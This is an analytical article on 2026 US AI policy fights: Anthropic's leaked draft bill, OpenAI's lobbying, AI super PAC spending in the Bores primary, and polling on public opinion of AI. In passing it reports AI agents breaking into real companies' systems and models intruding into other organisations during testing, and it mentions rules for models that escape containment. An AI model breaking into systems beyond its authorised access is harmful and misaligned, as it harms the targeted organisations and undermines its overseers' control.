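Hashim thought the draft's provisions on security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act. He thought the rest reflected Anthropic's wish to protect itself from a capricious administration that had targeted it. Mowshowitz similarly thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against it than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

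That fear had a basis, because over the summer the administration used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls". After that experience, Anthropic would naturally want a judge to decide.

Mowshowitz accepted a role for judges but objected to when they would step in. He wanted the government to be able to take a dangerous model down first and face a quick court challenge afterward. An administration with a grudge could abuse this power, and a lab could lose weeks of sales before it won its case. Still, Mowshowitz has the better argument for the gravest risks, as long as the challenge is quick, because a court can lift an unjustified ban but can't undo the release of a pathogen.

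### Anthropic's defense and retreat

On the day of the leak, an Anthropic spokesperson said, "This bill represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework," a policy plan the company had published in June. The spokesperson called the policies "sensible" and said Congress should act on them.

By Monday 19 October, Cimino had posted a longer and more apologetic statement on X, much of which Mowshowitz reproduced. Cimino wrote that federal policymakers had wanted to know what the framework would look like "in bill form", so Anthropic had written it as a bill and shared it with a small number of offices. The draft left out some of what the company wanted, such as Amodei's ideas about slowing the industry down, which were so new that the company was still working out whether to turn them into law.

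Cimino then went through the main criticisms and conceded the most on preemption. He said that the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. The revision would change the draft's substance, because state rules on outside evaluation were one of the three categories that the leaked version would have preempted.

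Cimino defended a meaningful burden of proof for blocking, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison worked against Anthropic, because under the workplace safety law the government can get a temporary order from a judge without notifying the employer, even though the hazards are much smaller. Cimino also thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", although he had just defended them on the grounds that they were California's.

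Mowshowitz saw all this as adjustments by someone who had not grasped the central objection. A company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept, and later negotiation usually weakens a bill. He was dismayed that Anthropic had offered this text as a starting point as late as September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies. The distrust that Curi reported after the retreat is understandable, since offices had spent time on a draft that Anthropic no longer fully supported.

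Amodei gave his own explanation on Monday 7 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he described the document as less than a formal bill and acknowledged that he had not read it. He said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that the team had gone further than he intended by producing a complete document, with preemption language that was too broad. He also said that the company's position had not changed, and that he would personally join its lobbying in Washington and the states in the coming months.

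His account is hard to reconcile with the two earlier ones. The spokesperson had called the text "this bill" and recommended it to Congress. Cimino had written that policymakers asked to see the framework in bill form, which would mean they had requested a complete document. Perhaps Amodei had approved a few sample paragraphs and his staff gave the offices the full draft they wanted. A chief executive preparing an IPO and fighting the Pentagon in court could easily have missed a draft that went to only a few offices. But the admission reflects badly on how the company handled the matter, since Amodei had spent the year arguing that getting this law right was urgent.

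### Anthropic's record on preemption

Anthropic had never opposed preemption outright. In June 2025, when Republicans in Congress wanted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, Amodei wrote in The New York Times that the ban was "far too blunt an instrument". Quartz quoted him as saying that "without a clear plan for a federal response," it would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. Semafor's *The CEO of AI company Anthropic warns against deregulation* reported that he wanted a national framework requiring leading companies to disclose their safety policies.

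Anthropic later supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In June 2026, it published the Advanced AI Framework while Congress was negotiating a deal that would trade preemption for online safety legislation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described the framework as an attempt to set the terms of a debate that was moving ahead largely without the company. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic at the time wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal.

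Cimino described the condition similarly in October, writing that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard". So a bill with preemption did not by itself contradict the company's position. The test is whether the draft was as rigorous as the June proposal, which Amodei set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

The draft follows the June proposal on several points, with provisions on outside testing, strong security and prompt reporting of incidents. Amodei had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" in the use of the power to block models, and under the draft a court would provide that protection. The draft would also go further than SB 53, because California can't block a model.

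The draft's enforcement provisions were weaker than those Amodei proposed in June. He wanted models tested either by a government agency or by private evaluators who were "authorized and inspected" by the government and followed set standards. Under the draft, evaluators would certify themselves and Commerce could not set standards for them. The June proposal would have let the government block a model that presented "unacceptable risks" in any of four areas, including automated AI research that speeds up the other dangers. By October, the risk had to be imminent and come from one of three causes, and Commerce had to prove it from scratch.

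Cimino's practical excuse was that some members of Congress will not vote for any AI law that leaves the states free to regulate. He may well be right, but that is a reason to concede preemption late in a negotiation and get something in return. Anthropic put it in the opening offer, along with a federal standard weaker than the one it had proposed four months earlier. Its head of state and local government relations had told Politico that the company hoped states would keep passing ever-stronger safety laws.

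The draft therefore contradicted Anthropic's position, because the company had set a condition for preemption and then wrote a bill that failed to meet it. In June Amodei proposed regulating AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates new airliners, which manufacturers must prove are safe before they carry passengers. Under the October draft, a lab could release a model unless the government proved in court that the model was dangerous.

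## Lobbying, political money and ties to Trump

OpenAI's lobbying, like Anthropic's, annoyed people in October. Curi also reported that Alex Bores, the Democratic assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, had criticized OpenAI in response to a LinkedIn post on frontier AI governance by the company's Chris Lehane. Bores called OpenAI's proposals vague and said it ultimately wants to block states from regulating.

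Bores is not neutral, since a super PAC that OpenAI's president helps fund had spent about $8 million in 2026 to keep him out of Congress. But OpenAI has published a good deal about what it wants and has a record in several states, so both charges can be checked, and the evidence supports the second better than the first.

### OpenAI's proposals

Lehane had set out the company's program on its website on 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he listed four aims:

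- mandatory national safety rules, based on what a model can do, for the handful of labs at the frontier
- support for state laws until Congress acts
- voluntary standards that the labs would start developing together now
- compatible international rules, including rules on when development should slow or stop

Lehane endorsed four California bills that were on their way to Governor Gavin Newsom. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules for AI auditors. SB 1119 would protect children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would require gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards. Lehane also wanted the law to require a company to notify any organization whose systems its models break into during development or testing. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face that summer.

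The program is vague about the measures that would restrict OpenAI the most. Lehane wrote that governments should set shared safety thresholds for slowing or stopping development, but he did not suggest any. He also did not name a federal bill, writing only that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". In a later paper on cybersecurity, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company lists "pacing the frontier" among its three goals and promises concrete proposals on it "soon".

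OpenAI published its first blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026. In it, OpenAI acknowledged early signs of recursive self-improvement and asked for mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center. Expert readers disagreed about the blueprint. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought it exceeded expectations "a lot" but cautioned that the details of implementation matter. Khan (2026), in a review also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined it provision by provision for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, and found that it relied on prerequisites OpenAI had not stated.

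The other companies are not much clearer. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent proposals from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found plenty of variety but no "clear rules". The reception of Anthropic's draft bill suggests why a company might prefer not to propose clear rules.

OpenAI has a decent answer to the charge of vagueness, because it has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's plan for outside experts to review the safety of models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported the endorsement, by a top executive. Anyone can read the bill and see what OpenAI is willing to accept. But the endorsement also supports Bores's other charge, because the July version of the act would preempt the three main state laws on frontier AI, the same three that Lehane's September post says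 OpenAI has supported.

### State laws as a floor or a ceiling

Lehane calls his approach to the states "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards one after another until these become a national standard in practice, and Congress eventually writes them into federal law. He had already described California, New York and Illinois in these terms in July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). The strategy grew out of the industry's failure to win a friendly federal law. In May, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that this effort was foundering and that Lehane was persuading Democratic states to pass laws that would advance his plan for a national one (Bordelon, 2026).

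Whether this blocks the states depends on what they may do once Congress has acted. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. Suppose ten states require labs to publish safety reports, and Congress then copies the requirement. If an eleventh state later learns the reports miss an important danger, it can add its own audit requirement under a floor, but under a ceiling it has to persuade Congress to add one.

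Lehane wrote that harmonizing the rules "does not mean freezing requirements in place", which sounds like a federal minimum that states could exceed. But he twice limited his support for state action with the words "until Congress acts", and he did not mention whether states could go further afterward. Since the bill that OpenAI backed would preempt the existing state laws, he seems more likely to have meant a federal standard that states could not exceed.

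Massachusetts legislators wanted the strictest state AI safeguards in the country. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reported OpenAI's objection on 20 August, and Bores later accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits there. Yet by 9 September Lehane was listing "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation among the measures OpenAI supported. He also conceded that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four California bills, and said a recent jump in AI capabilities had led it to reconsider.

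OpenAI has called for binding national AI safety rules, which Euronews described as a U-turn in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). It was not the first such reversal. In May 2023, Altman asked a Senate committee to regulate AI, but two years later he told another that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", according to Gioino's *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (2026).

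These positions are consistent if, as Stan (2026) concluded in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, OpenAI cares little about which legislature writes the law and consistently cares about "who holds the pen". This is a little harsh, because every company wants a hand in the laws that will bind it, but it fits the record better than Bores's version. Stan reports that OpenAI asked California to toughen a law it once fought, which a company that simply wanted to keep states out would not have done. OpenAI seems to want the states to act together, on terms it can accept, and then to stop.

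OpenAI replied to Axios that it talks to both parties and to statehouses. That may be true, but Bores had not accused the company of failing to do so.

### The super PACs

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favors light regulation, gave Bores a better reason for suspicion than anything Lehane wrote. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* lists its donors as industry leaders like Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir; and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By late June the network had raised over $100 million and intervened in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Stan says the super PACs backed by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz are spending heavily for a national framework that would override state rules.

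NOTUS does not name OpenAI among the donors, and Brockman, the company's president, is entitled to spend his own money as he likes. But he was helping to pay for a campaign against the man who wrote the RAISE Act while Lehane was praising the act. A state legislator considering an AI bill will probably pay more attention to the campaign than to Lehane's praise.

Bores warned before the vote that the spending would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress (Newsday, 2026). If he is right, counting wins and losses will understate the money's effect, because nobody records the bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce.

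Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. Fortune (2026) cited a count by Transformer, an AI policy publication, showing that AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections by late June. Groups that Transformer classed as "pro-safety" spent nearly $28 million of this, and "pro-innovation" groups spent $22 million.

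So the side that wants regulation was ahead at that point, largely thanks to an AI company. This is awkward for Murphy's plan to campaign against the industry's money, because much of that money was helping people who agree with him about regulation. Murphy could reply that he objects to companies buying influence over their own rules, whichever rules they prefer, and Anthropic would certainly benefit from allies in Congress. But Democrats who have accepted help from Public First Action would have trouble making that argument on television.

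The June totals also leave out the autumn campaign. NOTUS put Leading the Future's own spending slightly higher, at about $24 million, and reported that the network had $50 million in cash at the last filing deadline.

### Bores's defeat

Bores was a Palantir engineer before he entered politics. In 2026 he ran for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. AI regulation was a main part of his platform, and Leading the Future made him its top target. His was the only race up to that point in which the two camps of AI donors opposed each other. The district is heavily Democratic, so the primary on 23 June effectively decided who would win the seat.

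City & State (2026) reported that Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, came third with 11 percent.

The amounts differ by source. The most detailed figures are in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, an AI newsletter item.

| Spender | Purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, partly through its affiliate Think Big | Against Bores | $7.6 million to $8.15 million | Gioino; AInauten |
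| Groups with ties to Anthropic | For Bores | $19.26 million | AInauten |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | $10 million | NOTUS |
| All outside groups | | More than $40 million | Gioino |

The first three rows add up to about $37 million, reasonably close to Gioino's total. But the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* put all the AI money in the race at only about $20 million. If that is right, groups supporting Bores spent around $12 million. They comfortably outspent Leading the Future on either count. The Examiner also reports that the primary in Kentucky's 4th district, where Representative Thomas Massie was running, cost more, so Gioino was wrong to call this one the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

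Leading the Future could call the result a victory, and NOTUS described it as one of the network's first in a competitive election. But it is weak evidence of whether AI money sways elections. Lasher was Nadler's chosen successor and had $10 million of help from Bloomberg's group, which had no obvious connection to AI. Either advantage could explain a four-point margin in a field of eight. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing one supporter of the law, only for another to win. Axios saw no sign in the result that future candidates would avoid pro-safety positions.

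The attacks made Bores nationally famous, presumably unintentionally. The groups that supported him gained less from their spending. By AInauten's figure, perhaps two thirds of what pro-safety super PACs had spent nationwide by late June went into his race, which they lost. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that these groups had wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion". After 35 elections, Fortune concluded that the AI companies were "getting very little in return", though Kovacevich thought it too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure.

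On 15 September, after his defeat, Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. It had raised $10 million and hoped to raise $20 million more in 2027. It will work through advocacy groups already active in 11 battleground states and try to get them to agree on a minimum AI agenda. The approach is presumably modeled on the campaign for the RAISE Act, which took a coalition of 55 organizations to pass. Bores told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since his election, and 16 members of Congress in the week after Coxon resigned. All of them were Democrats. He said he was open to hearing from anyone, but his project may tie AI regulation to one party even if he doesn't intend it to.

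### The White House accord

Murphy also criticized Trump's closeness to the people who run the industry. He told Axios that Americans hate to see the president "cozying up to tech billionaires" while AI threatens their jobs. Newsday reported that alumni of Trump's administration were among the donors to Leading the Future. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump.

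The most visible occasion was the White House summit on 29 September, where Amodei did not mention the incidents on government websites. An Associated Press photograph from that day, which Pielemeier and colleagues used to illustrate their article, shows Trump talking to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, while Amodei addresses reporters outside the White House.

That month the administration and the companies signed the voluntary memorandum on the safety of super intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Less than three weeks before the summit, OpenAI's Lehane had written that AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". The accord was therefore inadequate by OpenAI's own standard. A company can reasonably accept a weak promise while asking for a strong law, but Trump could now point to the agreement when asked why there was no law.

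Ten days after the summit, the Super Intelligence Force cited the memorandum in its order to report incidents, so the accord was not purely a gift to the industry. Being close to Trump has not protected everyone, either. Amodei's private dinner with him came in the middle of Anthropic's court fight with the Pentagon. "Cozying up" is a fair description of Brockman's donations but not a very good one of Anthropic's year.

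In the week of Moreno's letter to Amodei, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to ask a narrower question than Murphy's, which was whether lobbying had weakened the federal rules for testing AI models. Those rules were weak. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) explains that an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could have access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any requirement for a license.

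It is much harder to establish whether lobbyists made the rules weak. OpenAI publicly asked for mandatory testing in the blueprint it published the day after the order. Altman also met congressional leaders that week. A company can ask for one thing in a blueprint and another in a private meeting, and Bores accuses OpenAI of more or less that. A simpler explanation is that the administration was worried about China, did not want to slow American companies down, and needed no persuading. Drafts of the order and records of meetings might settle the matter, but *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November.

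### AI in the midterm elections

Murphy wanted Democrats to campaign on the industry's political money and on data centers, and to "go on offense to protect workers and kids". Lehane gave nearly opposite advice on data centers. *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the day before the election, reported on a memo in which he compared backing a moratorium on them to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. That vote was popular at the time but later did great damage to Democrats who had cast it, Hillary Clinton above all. Lehane was predicting that politicians who opposed data centers would regret it by 2028, even if it might win them votes in 2026. He works for OpenAI, which needs the data centers, so he has an interest in politicians following his advice.

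The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that AI had become a prominent issue. Candidates talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that they blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Murphy had recommended all three subjects, along with a fourth that is missing from this list, the industry's political money.

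The result gives little support to Murphy's theory, because candidates of both parties ran on these issues, and an issue can be popular without giving either party an advantage. Transformer (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats who won by wide margins across the country presumably benefited from larger factors, and many would have won without mentioning AI.

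Transformer also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. This is somewhat better evidence for Murphy, since it suggests at least that candidates could accept help from pro-safety groups, or face attacks from industry groups, and still win. It also needs caution, because campaign groups choose whom to support, and one that mostly picks favorites will have an excellent record whatever its advertisements achieve. In a wave year, a group's record also depends heavily on how many of its candidates belonged to the winning party. In Bores's race in June, by contrast, the pro-safety groups had outspent their opponents and lost.

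The election did change who runs the committees, so senators like Warren and Blumenthal will soon be able to demand documents from AI companies as well as write letters about them. WilmerHale expected AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Passing a law is harder. Gioino compared AI with gun control, where most Americans have wanted stricter laws for decades and Congress has rarely acted. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but any bill would still need Trump's signature.

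## Whether the warnings turned the public against AI

Curi implied in October that talk of catastrophe had helped turn the public against AI. Axios had been blunter in March, in an article about chief executives "scaring America". The article presented their grim remarks alongside an NBC News poll but offered no evidence that the remarks had caused the poll result.

The available polls suggest that the September warnings changed Americans' general opinion of AI very little. Executives' predictions about jobs are a likelier cause of the backlash than their predictions of extinction. Showing that they turned the public against AI would require a poll question asked in the same words before and after the warnings. It would also help to know whether people who dislike AI give catastrophe as a reason. An experiment would be better still, because other events in September could also have changed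 opinion.

### The poll Axios cited

ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos conducted the poll that Curi cited. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. Seventeen percent called it extremely bad, and 2 percent called it extremely good. According to the full ABC News story, carried by the New Jersey station WOND Radio (2026), Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, with a margin of error of two points.

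The two shares add up to 99 percent, so almost nobody gave a neutral answer. Many people choose a neutral answer when pollsters offer one. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys to see how much the wording matters. In a survey by the Pew Research Center, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent chose the middle option. So Curi's "majority" is partly due to a question that led people to pick a side. But Roser found more negative than positive answers in all five surveys.

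Americans were more evenly split on whether AI was good for them personally. Half told Ipsos it was, and 49 percent said it was bad for them.

| Possible consequence | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

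Extinction comes last by a wide margin, but a third of the country still rates its risk as high, about as many as see a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier (34 percent). The ranking measures how likely people think each outcome is, which may differ from how much it affects their opinion of AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, as Hubinger does, might hesitate to call the risk "high" and still care about it more than about anything else in the table.

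Other polls got much larger numbers because they counted weaker concern. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September that about two thirds of respondents saw at least some risk of this. Later that month, 73 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent of the same respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

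### Opinion before and after September

AI was unpopular long before Coxon resigned. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March, only 26 percent viewed AI positively, according to The Greek Courier's (2026) repost of the NBC article. That made AI less popular than Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out Trump's deportations, Axios reported. In May, four months before Amodei asked for a slower pace, 71 percent of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast and 2 percent thought it too slow, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026).

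Quinnipiac has the most useful series because it asked the same question three times. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave the results for April 2025 and March 2026, and a second release under the same title, published on 30 September, added a result from after the warnings. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) gave August and September figures for a question Ipsos has asked since March. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) goes back to 2023 but, like Pew's figures, stops before September.

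| Pollster and answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% in August 2026, 39% on 17–20 September 2026 |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% in 2021, 52% in June 2026 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |

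In Quinnipiac's polls, negative opinion of AI rose 11 points in the year before the warnings and did not rise further after them. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the true change since March was probably between a fall of almost seven points and a rise of almost three.

The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose three points to its highest level so far, which the headline presents as news, but a change of that size could easily be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of three points, and the uncertainty in the difference between two such polls is about four points. The warnings may have moved opinion by about two points, which would fit both series.

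In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, so ignorance of the warnings can't explain the small effect. Even a clear rise would have been hard to attribute to executives, since Americans were also hearing about AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems.

Some evidence points the other way. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI risks very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September. The warnings may well have made people take the risks of AI more seriously without changing whether they like AI. Someone who already expected AI to do more harm than good could not give Quinnipiac a more negative answer after hearing Hubinger.

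The polls also measure only the effect of the September warnings. Hinton, Amodei and others had been warning of catastrophe for years, and this could have changed opinion gradually. Gallup's figures make that harder to believe, because the share of people who saw more harm than good in AI fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, while those warnings continued. Comparing countries helps little. Axios cited a 2025 Stanford report in which more than 80 percent of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Chinese people presumably hear less from Amodei, but the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth.

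Political leaning makes a large difference. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44. Both groups could hear the same executives, but conservatives could also hear Trump call the warnings a hoax, and liberals had watched the technology billionaires befriend a president they dislike. What people hear does seem to affect them, but they listen to politicians as well as to Amodei.

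One survey contradicts nearly all of this. Barrab (2026), in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reported for the New York Post that 56 percent of the 2,011 voters HarrisX interviewed in July had a favorable view of AI and 36 percent an unfavorable one. The sample is too large for chance to explain the result. The wording or order of the questions might explain it, since 72 percent of the same respondents agreed that AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks, and anyone who answered that question first would have had a benefit in mind. Because so many other pollsters found the opposite, the HarrisX result is probably inaccurate.

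### The reasons people give

Jobs come up in almost every survey. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025. Gallup found that 79 percent expected fewer jobs in the United States within ten years, and the share of adults under 30 who expected this rose by 13 points in a year. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) noted that worry about job loss appears throughout the center's research on AI, including surveys of workers and teenagers.

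However, only 30 percent of employed Americans told Quinnipiac in March that they were concerned about AI making their own job obsolete, though that was up from 21 percent. People were mostly predicting trouble for others, which they must have read or heard about. Executives such as Amodei are an obvious source.

Predictions of job losses are the best case for Axios's theory. Its March article was mainly about these predictions and hardly about extinction. Palantir CEO Alex Karp had told CNBC that AI would reduce the economic and political power of highly educated voters, many of them women and most of them Democrats, and improve the position of working-class people with vocational training. Such a forecast would probably make educated women dislike AI. But executives were not alone in predicting job losses, workers can see for themselves what a chatbot does, and the polls can't separate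 these influences.

Electricity bills can rank even higher than jobs when pollsters list them as an option, which Ipsos did not do in October. In a poll from early in the year, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent blackouts, and 21 percent lost jobs. Ramakrishnan and Sanders reported for the Associated Press in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (2026) that 53 percent were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

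The nearest measure of opinion on AI and children is a Quinnipiac question about education. In March, 64 percent of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in education, up ten points from 2025. Opinion was most favorable on health care, where 45 percent expected more harm and 43 percent expected more good.

Misinformation is a more everyday worry. In the same poll, 76 percent thought they could trust what AI tells them only some of the time or hardly ever. Twenty-eight percent had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated, and 38 percent wanted a complete federal ban on AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements.

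Distrust of AI companies is widespread. In September, 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 73 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The warnings may have done real damage to trust, since an executive who describes a danger and keeps building AI invites distrust. But trust was already low. Gallup had found that only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025, and in March 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

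Fear of catastrophe is one of many reasons people oppose AI, and for most it is probably not the main one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September 2026 that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but were optimistic about AI's contribution to science and wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

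One pattern in Quinnipiac's March poll fits the theory that talk about AI makes people fear it. Half of the people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who felt they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited about AI, by 12 percent to 3. NBC's pollsters, however, found that negative views become less common as education rises. Educated people presumably read more about the warnings than most, but they also use AI more at work and may have more to gain from it.

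### Opposition to data centers

Americans oppose data centers, a visible part of the AI industry, more strongly than they dislike AI itself. In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 66 percent opposed building new ones anywhere in the United States, and 72 percent opposed one in their own community. Opposition to a local center was 81 percent among Democrats and 58 percent among Republicans. Rural people were more opposed than city dwellers, by 78 percent to 69 percent. They also have more reason to think about the issue because, as Ramakrishnan and Sanders pointed out, companies plan to build most of the new centers in rural areas.

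Opposition to AI data centers predates September. In a March Quinnipiac poll, respondents opposed having one built in their community by 65 to 24 percent. When opponents were given three possible reasons and could choose more than one, 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use, and 41 percent noise. Extinction was not an option, so the poll can't rule it out as a motive, but the answers show that most opponents had practical objections. In June, the firm Echelon Insights asked voters which projects they would accept nearby, and AI data centers came last with 27 percent support, behind a nuclear power plant.

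Politicians noticed during the summer. Axios reported in August, about three weeks before Coxon resigned, that Republicans and AI chief executives were in "full panic mode" over data centers. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had boasted in 2025 of Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on AI infrastructure in the state, but in August 2026 he signed an order with strict new requirements for developers, whom he called "predatory". His Republican opponent wanted to halt the projects. In Wisconsin, a Republican ally of Trump was running ads against a Democrat who had suggested the state could become a global AI data hub.

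If anything in AI was a political liability that autumn, it was data centers. Local voters can blame a candidate for a huge data center and a higher power bill much more easily than for Amodei's views on superintelligence. The Democrats may have gained from the issue. In April, Americans were roughly split over which party they trusted more to handle AI. By October they preferred the Democrats by 26 to 19 percent, though 49 percent trusted neither party.

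### Experiments on warnings

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups came from the headlines or from chance.

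Hoes and Gilardi tested a common complaint among critics of the AI companies, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. In general, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

Executives can apparently frighten people, at least about the subject they are discussing. This gives Axios's theory some support and fits the October poll, in which extinction ranked last after more than a month of warnings. But being more afraid of extinction is different from disliking AI or opposing a data center. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also much less exposure than weeks of news, and the effect may fade within days.

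A direct test of the lawmakers' complaint would need at least four groups. One would read a warning such as Hubinger's, one a promise such as Pachocki's of new therapies, one both messages, and one something unrelated. Researchers would then ask everyone about their worry, their trust in the companies and their support for regulation. If the people who read both messages trusted the companies least, that would support the lawmakers' complaint about the mixed message. Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group, several times the size of an ordinary national poll, to reliably detect a three-point difference when opinion is near 50 percent.

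### The search for a better message

AI executives agree that they have a problem with the public. In March several told Axios privately that they feared a "ban AI" movement by the 2028 election. Axios described them as "lost and divided" on how to sound more uplifting until AI did more than write code for engineers or power agents that seem destined to take people's jobs. In August Axios reported that they still had not found a compelling message that would change opinion fast enough.

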